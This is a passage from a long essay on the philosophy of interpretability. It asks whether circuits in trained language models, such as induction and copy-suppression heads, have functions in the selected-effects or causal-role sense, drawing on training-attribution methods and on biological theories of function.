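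That method traces influence on a prediction, but a claim about a circuit concerns influence on the circuit. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) comes closer with a related technique that replaces the loss on a test example with a score for how well a head performs induction, and considers only that head's weights. The most influential training text was highly repetitive, including LaTeX, XML, database rows and a repeated nonsense string. The top 10 percent of samples accounted for up to half of the total influence. This is good evidence about the circuit's history, and it describes X more exactly than "text that repeats itself" does.

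Studies of this kind need both the checkpoints and the training text. Barez and colleagues say that public collections such as Pythia, whose training text is also public, have made systematic work on training possible. If a developer has released only a model's final weights, outsiders can test a circuit's current benefit but can hardly test its history.

### The triviality problem

The formula for the mean loss makes it too easy to say that a circuit "was built by updates that reduced loss". Each weight contributes −η times the square of its own slope to the total −η‖g‖², and a square is never negative. Under plain full-batch gradient descent, which computes every step from all the training text, each weight's movement therefore lowers the loss to first order, or leaves it unchanged if the slope is zero. In the example with two weights, each lowers the loss by η/4.

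The updates to any collection of weights reduced loss, whether the collection is an induction head, a head that nobody can interpret, or every thousandth weight in the network. So "it reduced loss" can't explain why the network has an induction head in particular. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, similarly calls it vacuously true that the training set as a whole caused the entire change in test loss between the initial and final weights.

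It helps to name X, because a claim about X can be false. In the example, the whole step reduced the loss on A but not on B. It also helps to say why the slope was negative. The simplified head in the previous section grew stronger because the copied token came next more often than the network was predicting. That is a fact about the text and copying, and it doesn't apply to every thousandth weight.

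Practical training doesn't even guarantee the trivial version:

- Training computes each step from a minibatch, a small sample of the text. If a weight's slope on the sample has the opposite sign to its slope on all the text, moving the weight raises the overall loss.
- Momentum mixes earlier gradients into each step, so a weight can keep moving in the same direction after the slope has reversed.
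- Weight decay shrinks every weight towards zero, whatever the slope. If a larger weight would lower the loss, shrinking it raises the loss.

Steps that are too large can also overshoot. Because of these complications, we have to measure whether a weight's movement lowered the loss. But such measurements don't support the general claim, because a movement can lower or raise the loss for reasons that have little to do with what any circuit computes.

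### Loss Change Allocation

Loss Change Allocation (*LCA*; Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2019) was an early attempt to measure this. It multiplies each weight's movement at every training step by the slope of the loss on the whole training set. A negative product means the weight's movement lowered the loss at that step, and a positive product means it raised the loss. The products should add up to the total change in loss.

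In one run on small photographs with a ResNet, a common type of image classifier, a first-order sum, which uses only the slopes at the start of each step, overstated the fall in loss by nearly 1,200 percent because the slopes change during a step. Also taking slopes partway through each step cut the error to about 0.03 percent. The derivation of the triviality problem is also first-order, so it holds only for steps much smaller than those in that run.

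Excluding weights with no effect, an average of 50 to 58 percent of weights helped at any one step, depending on the network and the training method. In the ResNet, the figure was 50.7 percent. In a small digit classifier trained without momentum, it was still only 54 percent, so momentum can't fully explain why the figures are so low. Most weights helped on about half of the steps and hurt on the others, so the learning wasn't confined to a small group of weights. Lan and colleagues trained without L2 regularisation, which has much the same effect as weight decay, so their figures don't show how much decay would add.

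The first and last layers of the ResNet each raised the loss when the researchers added up their effects over all of training. Freezing the last layer at its random starting values lowered the final training loss, although neighbouring layers then helped less. The researchers suspected that the last layer was responding too late to changes in the others. When they reduced its momentum so that its updates depended more on recent gradients, its total effect was to lower the loss.

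The last layer clearly shows how a component's current benefit can differ from its training history. It produces the class scores, so the finished network couldn't classify anything without it. Yet the changes to its own parameters during training had, on balance, increased the loss.

Loss Change Allocation assigns changes in loss to individual weights but does not by itself show which predictions improved. Its direct successor, POLCA, also splits the change by example. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) also replaced single weights with directions, which are combinations of weights that change together. They trained a small transformer to add three-digit numbers and grouped its predictions by when the loss fell along each direction. In POLCA's purest group, 97 percent of the predictions involved carrying a digit, compared with 79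 percent in the purest group from the older method and 51 percent in the purest group from ordinary loss curves.

In a model trained on Wikipedia, the loss fell on some groups while it rose on others. Movement that lowered the loss on noun phrases that rename something also raised it on similar phrases in lists, though the falls were generally larger than the rises. The largest of these models had 40 million weights. A direction can also combine weights from all over a network, so crediting a direction with reducing the loss does not yet credit a particular circuit.

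### Dependence

X can drive the updates that build a circuit without being necessary for it. Pruthi and colleagues point out that if the training set contains two copies of an influential example, deleting one will probably change nothing, even though the copies together mattered. *Reciprocity in Machine Learning* (2022) distinguishes crediting something for what it contributed during training from crediting it for the difference its removal would make.

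The same could happen with whole kinds of text. LaTeX may have contributed much to the formation of an induction head, but if it had been missing, XML might have contributed instead. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, induction heads continued to develop even when 95 percent of the samples in a stretch of training had no effect on the weights. The claim that LaTeX built a head is therefore separate from the claim that no such head would exist without LaTeX, and testing the second requires training without LaTeX.

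A circuit can also depend on X even if X drove none of the updates to the circuit's own weights. Chen and colleagues point out that training text may affect an induction head indirectly, through the earlier head that records previous tokens. If training on X built only the earlier head, and training on other text then built the induction head, the induction head would still depend on X.

### Optimality

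A circuit may form only because the training text has a certain feature, and still handle that feature poorly. The simple induction head matches only one token, so it can match the wrong "Mrs". A head that also matched the token before "Mrs" might make fewer such mistakes. A network could develop the one-token head only because its training text contains repetition, even though its weights could also have held a better one.

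A better version of a circuit could be "available" in two senses: some setting of the network's weights would produce it, or gradient descent could have reached it from its starting point. A circuit might be the best that gradient descent could reach but far from the best that the architecture allows. Ablation can't show whether a better version was available in either sense, because it only compares the network with and without the existing circuit. Showing that takes a search through the alternatives or, in simple enough cases, a mathematical proof.

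The best circuit for X may also be worse for the network as a whole. In the worked example, the circuit gave a loss of 1.00 on X and 3.05 on everything else. Suppose a rival would lower the loss on X to 0.90 but raise the rest to 3.10. The mean loss would then be 0.1 × 0.90 + 0.9 × 3.10 = 2.88, which is higher than the original circuit's 2.845. Since training lowers the mean loss, it would not favor the rival just for being better on X.

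## Whether gradient descent selects circuits for what they do

The plover's display has a reason because natural selection favoured birds that deceived predators. Saying the same of a circuit means treating gradient descent as a kind of selection, which is questionable because gradient descent adjusts a single network that has no offspring. How much this difference matters depends on which of the two main theories of function in the philosophy of biology one accepts.

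### Two theories of function

Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that the function of a thing is Z if the thing is there because it does Z, and Z happens because the thing is there. The claim that a circuit exists because it reduces loss has almost the same form. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander later used natural selection to explain how a thing can be there because of what it does. On their selected-effects theory, an item's function is the past effect that explains why selection kept it or built it up. *Functions and Populations* (Garson 2024) gives the example of zebra stripes. The leading theory is that biting flies avoid landing on stripes. If so, striped zebras left more offspring than plain ones because flies avoided them, and the function of the stripes is to deter flies.

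Robert Cummins proposed the causal-role theory of function in 1975. One picks a capacity of the whole system and explains it by the simpler things its parts do. A part's function is whatever it contributes to that capacity now, regardless of its history.

The two theories usually agree about an ordinary induction head, but they come apart in less ordinary cases:

| Case | Causal-role function | Selected-effects function |
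|---|---|---|
| A head that training built up because it copied | Copying | Copying |
| A head with identical weights that an engineer wrote by hand | Copying | None from training |
| The trained head after damage, when it can no longer copy | None | Copying, which it now fails to do |
| The trained head, when it happens to help with a task that was absent from training | Helping with that task | Copying only |

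In *A generalized selected effects theory of function*, Garson (2016) thinks a theory of function should separate functions from lucky accidents. A nose helps people breathe and holds up their glasses, but only helping them breathe is its function. He also thinks the theory should explain why the trait exists and allow for malfunction. The selected-effects theory does all of this, whereas on the causal-role theory a damaged attention head has lost its function and so can't malfunction. But Garson accepts that biologists sometimes use "function" in the causal-role sense. That sense may be enough for a researcher who wants to predict what a network will do next.

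Circuit diagrams make it easy to confuse what a circuit does with what it is meant to do. Millikan, in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, points out that the diagram that comes with a clothes dryer shows how the dryer is meant to work, which is why it helps when the dryer breaks. A diagram of an induction circuit looks similar, but it is a causal-role analysis of what one network does.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, imagine a more extreme case than the handwritten head, an untrained language model whose random starting weights happen to match those of a fully trained one. The two models would behave identically, but Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that the untrained model's internal states would have no functions, so nothing would make some of its outputs correct and others mistaken. Even a little further training would begin to give those states functions.

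### The argument for selected effects

The argument that circuits have such functions is short:

1. A function of an item is a past effect that explains why the item is present.
2. Gradient descent strengthens or weakens weights according to their effect on the loss.
3. For some circuits, that effect came about through doing E. (For an induction head, E is copying.)
4. So E is a function of those circuits.

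Premise 1 is too broad. On a beach, soft rocks wear away and hard ones remain, so resisting erosion explains why the remaining rocks are there. But as Garson says, resisting erosion isn't the purpose of a rock's hardness, and a rock that wears away hasn't malfunctioned.

Neural networks contain something similar. Many use neurons that output zero whenever their total input is negative. If a neuron's input is negative on every training example, its output is zero on all of them, and so is the slope of the loss for each of its weights. Without weight decay, gradient descent won't change those weights unless changes elsewhere in the network alter the neuron's input. The zero output explains why the neuron has stayed as it is, but it isn't for anything, because it persists whether or not it lowers the loss. The premise therefore has to require that the item is present because some process favoured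 the effect.

Premise 2 is roughly right, though "their effect" needs qualifying. Natural selection responds to what existing variants do, whereas gradient descent responds to the slope, which measures how the loss would change if a weight were slightly different. A circuit whose weights are already ideal has a slope of zero, however much the network depends on it.

Such a circuit stays in place because any small change to it would raise the loss, and later steps would tend to reverse the change. This is easier to see with weight decay. With a decay rate λ, each step subtracts η(∂L/∂w + λw) from the weight w, so w holds steady only where −∂L/∂w = λw. If w = 2 and λ = 0.1, increasing w must reduce the loss at a rate of 0.2 nats per unit for w to hold steady. A weight with no effect on the loss shrinks by a fraction ηλ at every step. With η = 0.001 and the same λ, it halves in about 7,000 steps.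 Recent natural selection similarly maintains a trait that would otherwise degenerate.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) compare training to artificial selection. The main difference they see is that changes to the weights are directed, while mutations are random. That difference seems to help the argument, since it ties each change more closely to its benefit.

Premise 3 moves from weights to circuits. Let u be how strongly the first head of an induction circuit records the previous token, and v how strongly the second head uses that record, so that the strength of copying is a = uv. Then

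∂L/∂u = v · ∂L/∂a.

If v is zero, the slope for u is zero too, and training can't strengthen the record for the sake of copying. Something else would have to build up the first head until the second began to use it. In practice, random starting weights are small but almost never exactly zero, so both heads may get a weak push from the start. Whether copying explains the growth of the first head as well as the second therefore depends on the training run. The evidence that it explains the growth of the second is fairly good, since Chen, Luo and Pan traced much of the influence on induction heads to highly repetitive text.

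### One network and no population

The main objection is that gradient descent doesn't select anything. The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin distinguished two kinds of change. In transformational change, each member of a group changes, as stars do when they age. In variational change, the proportions of different members change, as in Darwin's theory, where some variants leave more descendants than others. Gradient descent appears to be transformational, because it alters one network rather than choosing from a population of them.

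Sober drew the related conclusion that natural selection explains why zebras generally have stripes, but not why any particular zebra has them. Similarly, if a school admits only children who can already read, the admissions test explains why everyone in the class can read, but not why any particular child can. Neander replied that selection also affects which traits arise, because it multiplies the precursors from which later improvements can come. Garson accepts her point but thinks that it still explains only why a population contains the trait. To explain an individual zebra's stripes, he would look to inheritance and development.

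Garson thinks the dispute hardly matters to biologists, who usually want to explain zebras in general. It matters more for neural networks, because "why does this network have an induction head?" is a question about an individual. But Sober's argument doesn't count against answering it by reference to loss. Gradient descent is more like a teacher than an admissions test, because this network acquired the head through it, and the effect on the loss shaped every step. So training can explain why an individual has a trait, which natural selection perhaps cannot.

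This leaves the objection that a teacher doesn't select either, which Garson's own theory partly answers. On his generalised selected-effects theory, an item's function is an activity that caused its differential reproduction or its differential retention, meaning that it lasted better than the alternatives. His example is synapses, the connections between neurons. As a brain develops, some synapses survive and others disappear because of what they do, though none reproduces. He thinks it would be arbitrary to say that natural selection creates functions but this process doesn't, since both explain why something is present in much the same way.

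The rocks on the beach are a problem for this theory, since they too last for different lengths of time. Garson's critics made the problem harder by imagining rocks that grind against one another in a tumbler, so that each affects how long the others survive. In his 2024 paper, Garson therefore requires a population in a particular sense. Its members must be of the same type, and they must affect one another's prospects by using a common resource, as animals do at a water hole. Rocks in a tumbler use no common resource. (Going back to requiring reproduction would not remove every such case. One critic of the traditional theory imagined a faulty machine in which smooth ball bearings are more likely to fall into gaps, where the machine duplicates them. Smooth bearings become common, but smoothness has no function.)

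Parts of a neural network share something like a resource, the error that remains to be corrected. The token that the simplified copying head copies is right 30 percent of the time. If other heads have already used stored associations to raise the copied token's probability to 30 percent, the slope for copying is zero on average, and the copying head won't grow. The success of one part removes the pressure that would have built the other. This is a more definite version of the competition that Elhage and colleagues speculated about.

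The fit is still imperfect, because synapses disappear but a transformer ends training with as many attention heads as it began with. Training preserves or eliminates ways of using those heads. Garson's theory would fit better if half-formed computations counted as the competing variants. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) takes a similar view, describing the random starting weights as abundant variation from which gradient descent amplifies the useful patterns and diminishes the others. That is probably part of what happens, but gradient descent also moves weights to values that were nowhere in the starting network, which sorting the initial variation can't explain.

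Brandon Conley has proposed a way to give synapses functions without relaxing the traditional theory. In Millikan's terms, a mechanism with a function of its own can pass a "derived" function to the things it produces. The mechanism that prunes synapses evolved to produce useful ones, so a surviving synapse inherits a function from it. Similarly, engineers built gradient descent to produce networks with low loss, so an induction head could inherit its function from that purpose, without a population of rivals. Its function would then depend partly on what the engineers wanted, even though they never thought of the copying it does.

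Garson doesn't intend his theory to cover artifacts, and a trained network is an artifact even if nobody designed its circuits, so it is uncertain whether induction heads have functions in his sense. But the selected-effects theory's central requirement is that an item's benefit help explain why the item is there. Gradient descent can meet that requirement whether or not biologists would call it selection.

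### Dretske's structuring causes

Fred Dretske's account of learning avoids the population problem because it is about changes within one individual. When a room gets cold, the drop in temperature triggers the thermostat to start the furnace, but only because an electrician connected the two. Dretske called this kind of background cause a structuring cause. In learning, he argued, the structuring cause is the fact that an internal state reliably indicates some condition. The state comes to control behaviour because of that fact, and thereby acquires the function of indicating the condition.

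This describes the second head in an induction circuit quite well. The triggering cause of the prediction "sat" is the second "cat". The structuring cause is that, during training, a match with an earlier token was a good sign of what would come next. As with the simplified copying head, the more reliable the sign, the more strongly training connects the match to the output.

Dennett was sceptical of Dretske's search for a causal role for meanings. He thought it presupposed systems that track what is appropriate in a principled way, when real systems only approximate that ideal. An induction head falls short of it, as the confusion over "Mrs Potter" shows. But to explain how training connected the head, we need only a sign that was reliable enough to lower the average loss.

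### Shape or colour

Sober illustrated "selection for" with a toy that sorts balls by size. The smallest balls, which are all green, fall through every layer to the bottom. The toy selects green balls, but it selects them for being small, because it would let a small red ball through and stop a large green one. It is harder to say which feature matters when a network learns from two that always occur together.

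Suppose a classifier has to learn the label "yes" for some objects and "no" for others. In the training data, every "yes" is red and round and every "no" is blue and square. Let s be +1 for round and −1 for square, and let c be +1 for red and −1 for blue. The network computes the score z = w_s·s + w_c·c and gives "yes" the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). With y equal to 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the slopes are

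∂L/∂w_s = (p − y)s and ∂L/∂w_c = (p − y)c.

Since s and c are equal on every training example, the two slopes are also equal. If both weights start at zero, they grow at the same rate. Suppose training stops when both have reached 2, so that a red, round object scores 4. A red square then scores 0, which favors neither class, because its color and shape terms cancel out.

Now suppose the network receives colour as a stronger signal, with c equal to +3 or −3. The slope for colour is always three times the slope for shape, so w_c grows to three times w_s. A score of 4 for a red, round object then requires w_s = 0.4 and w_c = 1.2. Shape contributes 0.4, and colour contributes 1.2 × 3 = 3.6, or 90 percent of the score.

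| Object | Probability of "yes", equal signals | Probability of "yes", stronger colour signal |
|---|---|---|
| Red and round | 98% | 98% |
| Blue and square | 2% | 2% |
| Red and square (never in training) | 50% | 96% |
| Blue and round (never in training) | 50% | 4% |

Shape and colour had the same role in the training data, but the second network relies mainly on colour. This reliance on colour also slowed its learning of shape. At w_s = 0.4, the slope for shape on a red, round object was only −0.02, but it would have been −0.40 if the network had no access to colour.

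In this case the history is determinate even though shape and colour were perfectly correlated. They reached the network through different weights, so one can calculate how much each contributed to lowering the loss. Both features contributed equally in the first network, while colour contributed much more in the second. If the network had been trained only on black-and-white images in which the two colours looked the same, colour couldn't have contributed at all.

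### Whether there is a fact about what was selected

Jerry Fodor thought that problems of this kind were fatal to the notion of "selection for", an argument he developed at length with Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010). When two features have always occurred together, saying that selection favoured one and not the other implies something about what would have happened if they had occurred separately. A breeder could distinguish the features by having one of them in mind, and a law of nature could distinguish them by connecting success with one in particular. But natural selection has no mind, and Fodor argued that there are no such laws, because whether a trait helps depends on everything else about the organism and its surroundings.

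Like natural selection, gradient descent has no mind, but it follows an exact rule. For any network and labelled example, the rule determines how every weight would move, even if no such example occurred in training. Fodor's argument is therefore weaker against gradient descent than against natural selection.

It still has some force. To calculate how the classifier would change after seeing a red square, one has to label the square. The label "yes" would strengthen the weight for colour and weaken the one for shape, and "no" would do the opposite. The training data don't determine which label is right. If the people who made the data wanted to find apples, the right label might be "no", and if they wanted to find red things, it would be "yes".

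Dennett uses a vending machine to make a similar point. Its coin detector rejects some coins, and which rejections are errors depends on the purposes of the people who use the machine, not on any deep fact about the detector. He also thinks that biologists can't say what a trait was selected for without some interpretation, because in practice it is so hard to tell which property caused it to be selected.

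Millikan replies that this difficulty concerns what we can know: "Indeterminate evidence for history is not indeterminate history." She accepts that selection can be indeterminate, but thinks this happens only locally. When we interpret a person's beliefs, we can offset a change in what one belief is about by changing many others, so indeterminacy can spread through the whole interpretation. Selection pressures don't depend on one another in that way, so if the function of a peacock's tail is indeterminate, that doesn't make the function of its heart any less determinate.

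She describes two kinds of local indeterminacy. Her example of the first is a peacock's tail, which is a compromise between flying and attracting a mate, because these favour different shapes. Her example of the second is a frog that flicks out its tongue at a fly. The cause of its success could be the presence of a fly, of food or of certain proteins, and she doubts there is a principled way to choose among these descriptions. She rules out "small black speck", because specks that aren't food don't help frogs reproduce.

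Like the peacock's tail, the classifier with equal signals serves two features at once, though the two features never conflicted in training. A circuit that detects round objects could also raise the frog's problem. If "round" and "without corners" pick out the same objects and the network computes them in the same way, no record of the updates will support one description over the other.

Millikan seems right that the training history determines which feature a circuit used to lower the loss, to the extent that the network handles the features separately. But Dennett also seems right that this history may not determine which feature the task was about. Researchers who say what a circuit is "for" can mean either feature, and knowing every training update would often identify only the first.

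A function can also cover cases that never influenced selection. Millikan says her digestive system is designed to digest French fries, even though nothing selected it for fries in particular, because digesting them follows from its general design. The same reasoning applies to an induction head that continues a random sequence of tokens. Perhaps no such sequence occurred in training, but continuing it follows from the operation that training favoured.

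In *Function, Natural Design, and Animal Behavior*, Allen and Bekoff argue that a trait can have a function without being designed for it. Scratching fleas is one function of a dog's paw, but they would say the paw is designed for that only if evolution had modified it for that purpose. By analogy, translation would be one function of the head that helps with translation if that help was part of why training kept the head. The head would be designed for translation only if training had also reshaped it to translate better.

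### What language models are selected to represent

Philosophers are having a similar argument about whether the internal states of language models represent the world. Many start from teleosemantics, the view that a state represents something if it has the function of carrying information about it. On this view, a circuit needs more than just any function to represent the world, since an induction head could have the function of copying without representing anything outside the text.

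Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some states of language models meet the stronger requirement. Their clearest case is fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Suppose judges compare pairs of answers and always prefer the more accurate one, and training makes the preferred answers more probable. Internal states that carry information about the world will then persist because they help the model give true answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that these states have the function of carrying that information.

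Coelho Mollo and Millière are more tentative about ordinary text prediction. In a 2026 blog post about the paper, they say the claim is most plausible for formal domains such as board games. A model that learns only to predict legal moves may develop states that track the positions of the pieces, because the positions determine which moves are legal. In experiments on such models, researchers found states that encode the board and affect the predictions.

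*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 conference paper, interprets the same selection history differently, arguing that pre-trained models represent statistics about which words occur together and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs instead of the world. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, likewise objects that this history gets its connection to the world from human raters.

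This is the problem of shape and colour again, with "true" and "true according to the raters" as the two features. They differ only when the raters are wrong, and the update then follows the raters' judgement, because the facts can affect this kind of training only through what the raters prefer. That supports the critics' description of what fine-tuning rewards. But a state that tracks the facts may still be the best available way to predict what well-informed raters will prefer. Its usefulness would then depend on both the facts and the raters, and there may be no principled way to choose a single description, as with Millikan's frog.

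Another objection is that fine-tuning is too small a part of training to make such a difference. In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) finds it odd that a "relatively marginal procedure" should decide whether a model's outputs are about anything, when pre-training accounts for most of what models can do. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that whether a system's states have content doesn't depend on how impressive the system is. Many simple organisms, for example, have states that represent things. This answer fits the selected-effects theory, on which a brief period of training can change what a state is for without much changing what the model can do.

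Other researchers put less weight on history. Harding proposed in 2023 that a pattern of activity in a language model represents something if it carries information about it, the model uses that information to perform a task, and the pattern can misrepresent. Researchers can test the first two conditions on a finished network. *Representation in large language models* (2025) adopts similar conditions but drops the one about misrepresentation, arguing that representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything by themselves. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that a match between the structure of a model's states and the structure of the world is not enough unless the model exploits the match in a way that explains its success at a task.

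These conditions are closer to causal-role functions than to selected effects, because a model whose weights had arisen by chance could still carry information and use it. Some historical theories are also less demanding than the traditional one. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) recommends the philosopher Nicholas Shea's theory, which relaxes many of the evolutionary commitments of earlier teleosemantics.

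Even if training gives internal states representational functions, those functions may be hard to put into words. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the contents of a model's states could be partly or wholly "alien", because the model learned under pressures unlike those on any animal. The classifier with equal signals is a very simple example, since its score corresponds to a sum of shape and colour for which English has no word.

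## Inferring a circuit's purpose from its structure

Training can give a circuit a function, but researchers usually begin with the finished network. They work out what one of its parts does and infer from that what the part is for. Archaeologists reason this way about objects whose makers left no instructions, and Dennett thinks biologists reason this way about organisms.

### Good design as evidence

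The Antikythera mechanism is a complicated assembly of ancient Greek bronze gears found in a shipwreck in 1900. Dennett says in his 1990 paper that it was almost certainly a model of the planets' motions, though it might have been a clock or the machinery for a moving statue. His proof is that it would have been a good model. Calculations of how fast its wheels turned fit what people then knew about the planets, which would be an extraordinary coincidence if it were a clock.

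The argument uses no evidence about what the maker intended, but it assumes the maker was competent. The same assumption can also rule out a purpose, since an object that would have made a clearly inferior cherry-pitter is less likely to be one.

Dennett's third example is the cerce, a device that medieval builders used in constructing cathedral vaults. The architectural historian Viollet-le-Duc thought it was movable staging. John Fitchen replied that it would have been too weak when extended, and that using it this way would have left irregularities that the vaults don't have. He concluded that it was just an adjustable template. Only the objection about weakness depends on the builders having been competent.

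Dennett calls this kind of reasoning reverse engineering. Miłkowski's *Reverse Engineering in Cognitive Science* quotes his definition, which is interpreting an artifact through "the design considerations that must have governed its creation". Gradient descent built induction heads without a designer, so a circuit's "considerations" would have to be the facts about the text and the loss that made its design useful.

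### Describing, explaining and rebuilding

"Reverse engineering" also has weaker and stronger meanings. Miłkowski separates three:

| Sense | What one does | With an induction head |
|---|---|---|
| Function from structure | Infer what a thing is for from how it is built | Conclude that the head is for exploiting repetition |
| Decomposition | Identify the parts and how they interact, and describe them more abstractly | Describe one head that records the previous token and another that matches and copies |
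| Rebuilding | Reproduce the system in a new form | Write a head by hand that does the same thing |

Interpretability researchers decompose a model when they describe a circuit. Miłkowski thinks it is almost trivial to say that a science does this, since nearly every science of complex systems does. When researchers add that the circuit is for something, they are inferring function from structure, which is much more contentious. People easily move from describing a circuit to assigning it a purpose because both results sound like statements about function.

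Building a replica from a decomposition can test it. If the replica works in the same way as the original, the decomposition can't have left out anything essential. Miłkowski cites Jerry Fodor's distinction between weak equivalence, in which two systems give the same outputs, and strong equivalence, in which they also share a causal process. A weakly equivalent replica shows only one way the job can be done, and even a strongly equivalent one doesn't show why the original exists.

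### What the design stance assumes

Dennett's design stance, which predicts what a thing will do from what its parts are for, has a similar ambiguity. Millikan compares a smoke alarm with a chess computer. Someone who knows only that the alarm is meant to sound when there is smoke can predict that it will. But knowing only that the computer is meant to win at chess gives little help in predicting its next move, which requires knowing something about how its program is supposed to win.

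Lowering the loss, like winning at chess and unlike sounding an alarm, is too general a goal to predict specific behaviour. Knowing only that an induction head lowers the loss doesn't tell us which token it will favour after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". If we know that the head copies whatever followed the earlier match, we can predict "sat" without knowing anything about loss. So when a description of a circuit predicts well, that is evidence that the circuit works as described, and only indirectly evidence of its purpose.

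It is also unclear whether the design stance requires a designer. *The design stance and its artefacts* (Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues, 2013) points out that Dennett dismisses designers' intentions when he discusses what artifacts are for, yet relies on designers when he explains the stance, citing the chess computer's programmers and, for organisms, "Mother Nature". The paper proposes replacing his design stance with two. Someone taking the intentional designer stance assumes that a rational agent gave the parts their functions. Someone taking the teleological design stance assigns the functions relative to their own goals and assumes nothing about any designer.

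In their example of the second version, investigators of a gas explosion may say that a light switch functioned as a detonator, although nobody installed it to set off gas. This version suits circuits, which have no designer. But calling the switch a detonator doesn't explain why it was there. Similarly, a researcher can correctly assign a function to a circuit without explaining why the circuit exists.

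### The heads that worked against the right answer

A part that seems to do harm is a problem for the assumption of good design. GPT-2 small contains a well-known example. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the model completes sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John, in which John gives someone a drink. They traced the answer, "Mary", to a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads.

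To find which heads directly affect the answer, they replaced each head's direct contribution to the output with its contribution on a similar sentence containing three unrelated names. They then measured the gap between the model's scores for "Mary" and "John". For three heads, the replacement made the gap much smaller, as one would expect of heads that supply the right name. For two others, 10.7 and 11.10 (numbered by layer and position), it made the gap larger. These two heads attend to names and lower the score of whichever name they attend to, in this case "Mary".

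Such heads can be mistakenly assigned a more sensible function than the one they perform. Wang and colleagues found that head 10.7 makes the model less likely to choose Mary, the correct answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes a description of the circuit by OpenAI's GPT-5 that instead labels the head a "subject suppressor". The subject is John, so suppressing it would help the model choose Mary.

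Dennett recommends that a biologist who asks why a bird lays four eggs start by assuming that four is better than three or five. Calculations about food and survival may support this. If they suggest five instead, the biologist should ask what the calculations left out rather than conclude that the bird is badly designed.

Wang and colleagues made this move in a single sentence. They speculated that the negative heads help the model "hedge", which would avoid a high loss when it is wrong. An invented example shows how hedging could pay. Suppose a model gives a name a probability of 99 percent and the only alternative 1 percent, but the name is right just 80 percent of the time. The mean loss is

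0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 4.61 = 0.93 nats.

If a head brings the name's probability down to 80 percent, the mean loss becomes

0.8 × 0.22 + 0.2 × 1.61 = 0.50 nats.

The head makes four out of five predictions worse but still cuts the loss by almost half. Testing it only on sentences where the name was right would only show it making predictions worse.

### Copy suppression

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied head 10.7 on web text like GPT-2's training data and found that it has a more specific function than hedging. In "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers predict "love" again because it has already appeared. The head detects that prediction, attends back to the earlier "love", and lowers the score for "love" as the next word. This leaves more probability for "war".

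The sentence about Mary now looks like a case where suppressing a copied word happens to be a mistake. The other heads predict "Mary" by copying it from earlier in the sentence, and head 10.7 suppresses it as it would suppress "love", though too weakly to change the model's top prediction. The original task left out all the text in which copying gives the wrong answer.

McDougall and colleagues checked each step of this account. They sampled from the 5 percent of predictions that the head helped most, and 80 percent of the sample met their criteria for copy suppression. They also examined the head's weights and found that, for 95.7 percent of the tokens in the model's vocabulary, predicting a token makes the head attend to that token more than to any other. For 84.7 percent, attending to a token puts it among the ten tokens whose scores the head lowers most.

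They then stripped the head down to copy suppression alone. The stripped-down head could respond only to earlier tokens that the model was strongly predicting, and could only lower those tokens' scores. This comes close to rebuilding the head from its description. Let D_all be how far the model's predictions move when the head's direct output is replaced by its average, and D_part how far they move when the stripped-down head takes over. The share of the head's effect that copy suppression accounts for is then

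1 − D_part / D_all = 76.9 percent.

The figure depends on what one counts as the head's effect:

| Measure of the head's effect | Share accounted for |
|---|---|
| How far the predictions move | 76.9% |
| Net change in loss | 82% |
| Size of the change in loss on each token, up or down | 45% |

The last figure is low partly because the head often has effects outside its main job, which make little difference on average. On individual tokens, it hurts almost as often as it helps. The 76.9 percent should also be compared with a baseline, since similar stripped-down versions preserved more than half of the effect of many other heads. Head 10.7 still had the highest share of the heads tested, so the account fits it best, but the margin is smaller than a comparison with zero would suggest.

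### What would have counted against the new reason

Looking for something left out is risky, because an interpreter could keep widening the search until any part looked useful. Dennett accepts that one can always contrive such a story, and thinks the test is whether it leads to false predictions elsewhere. The copy-suppression account would have failed if the head had suppressed tokens that the earlier layers weren't predicting, or if the cases where it helped most had been unrelated to copying. It could also have held only for names. But on repeated sequences of random tokens, head 10.7 suppressed the token that an induction head would copy, more than any other head in the model did.

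These results support a claim about the head's current benefit. McDougall and colleagues say plainly that they don't know why language models form such heads, and that the reason a head formed may differ from the main way it lowers the loss now. They consider three theories:

- The heads form to suppress naive copying by earlier heads.
- They form to reduce overconfidence of any kind. Removing the direct effect of head 10.7 is enough to turn the model from overconfident to underconfident, though this could be incidental.
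- They form because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to write predictions out, which biases it towards predicting the current token again.

The third theory can't be the whole explanation, since weaker copy suppression also occurs in the Pythia models, which use separate matrices. The head mostly doesn't suppress words such as "of" and "the", but McDougall and colleagues could explain this with all three theories, so it doesn't favour any of them. A better test would use training checkpoints to compare when the heads appeared. If the negative heads appeared before any other head had begun to copy, naive copying could hardly have produced them. McDougall and colleagues propose this comparison but don't carry it out.

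The simplified copying head from earlier shows why the first theory is attractive and what it leaves unexplained. The average slope for that head's weight a was p(c) − f, where p(c) is the probability of the copied token and f is how often it is right. Suppose other heads have already raised p(c) to 50 percent when f is only 30 percent. The slope is then +0.2, so training lowers a, if necessary below zero, where the head suppresses the token instead of copying it. But the same slope also weakens the heads that were copying too much, so the theory has to explain why training didn't simply correct them. The reason may be that a head in a late layer can respond to the combined prediction of all earlier layers, which an early head can't do.

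### Designers' intentions and the training record

According to Vermaas and colleagues, Vaesen and van Amerongen (2008) objected that people rely on designers' intentions more than Dennett allows. Psychologists disagree about how people decide what an artifact is for, but the competing traditions agree that the designer's intention matters to some extent.

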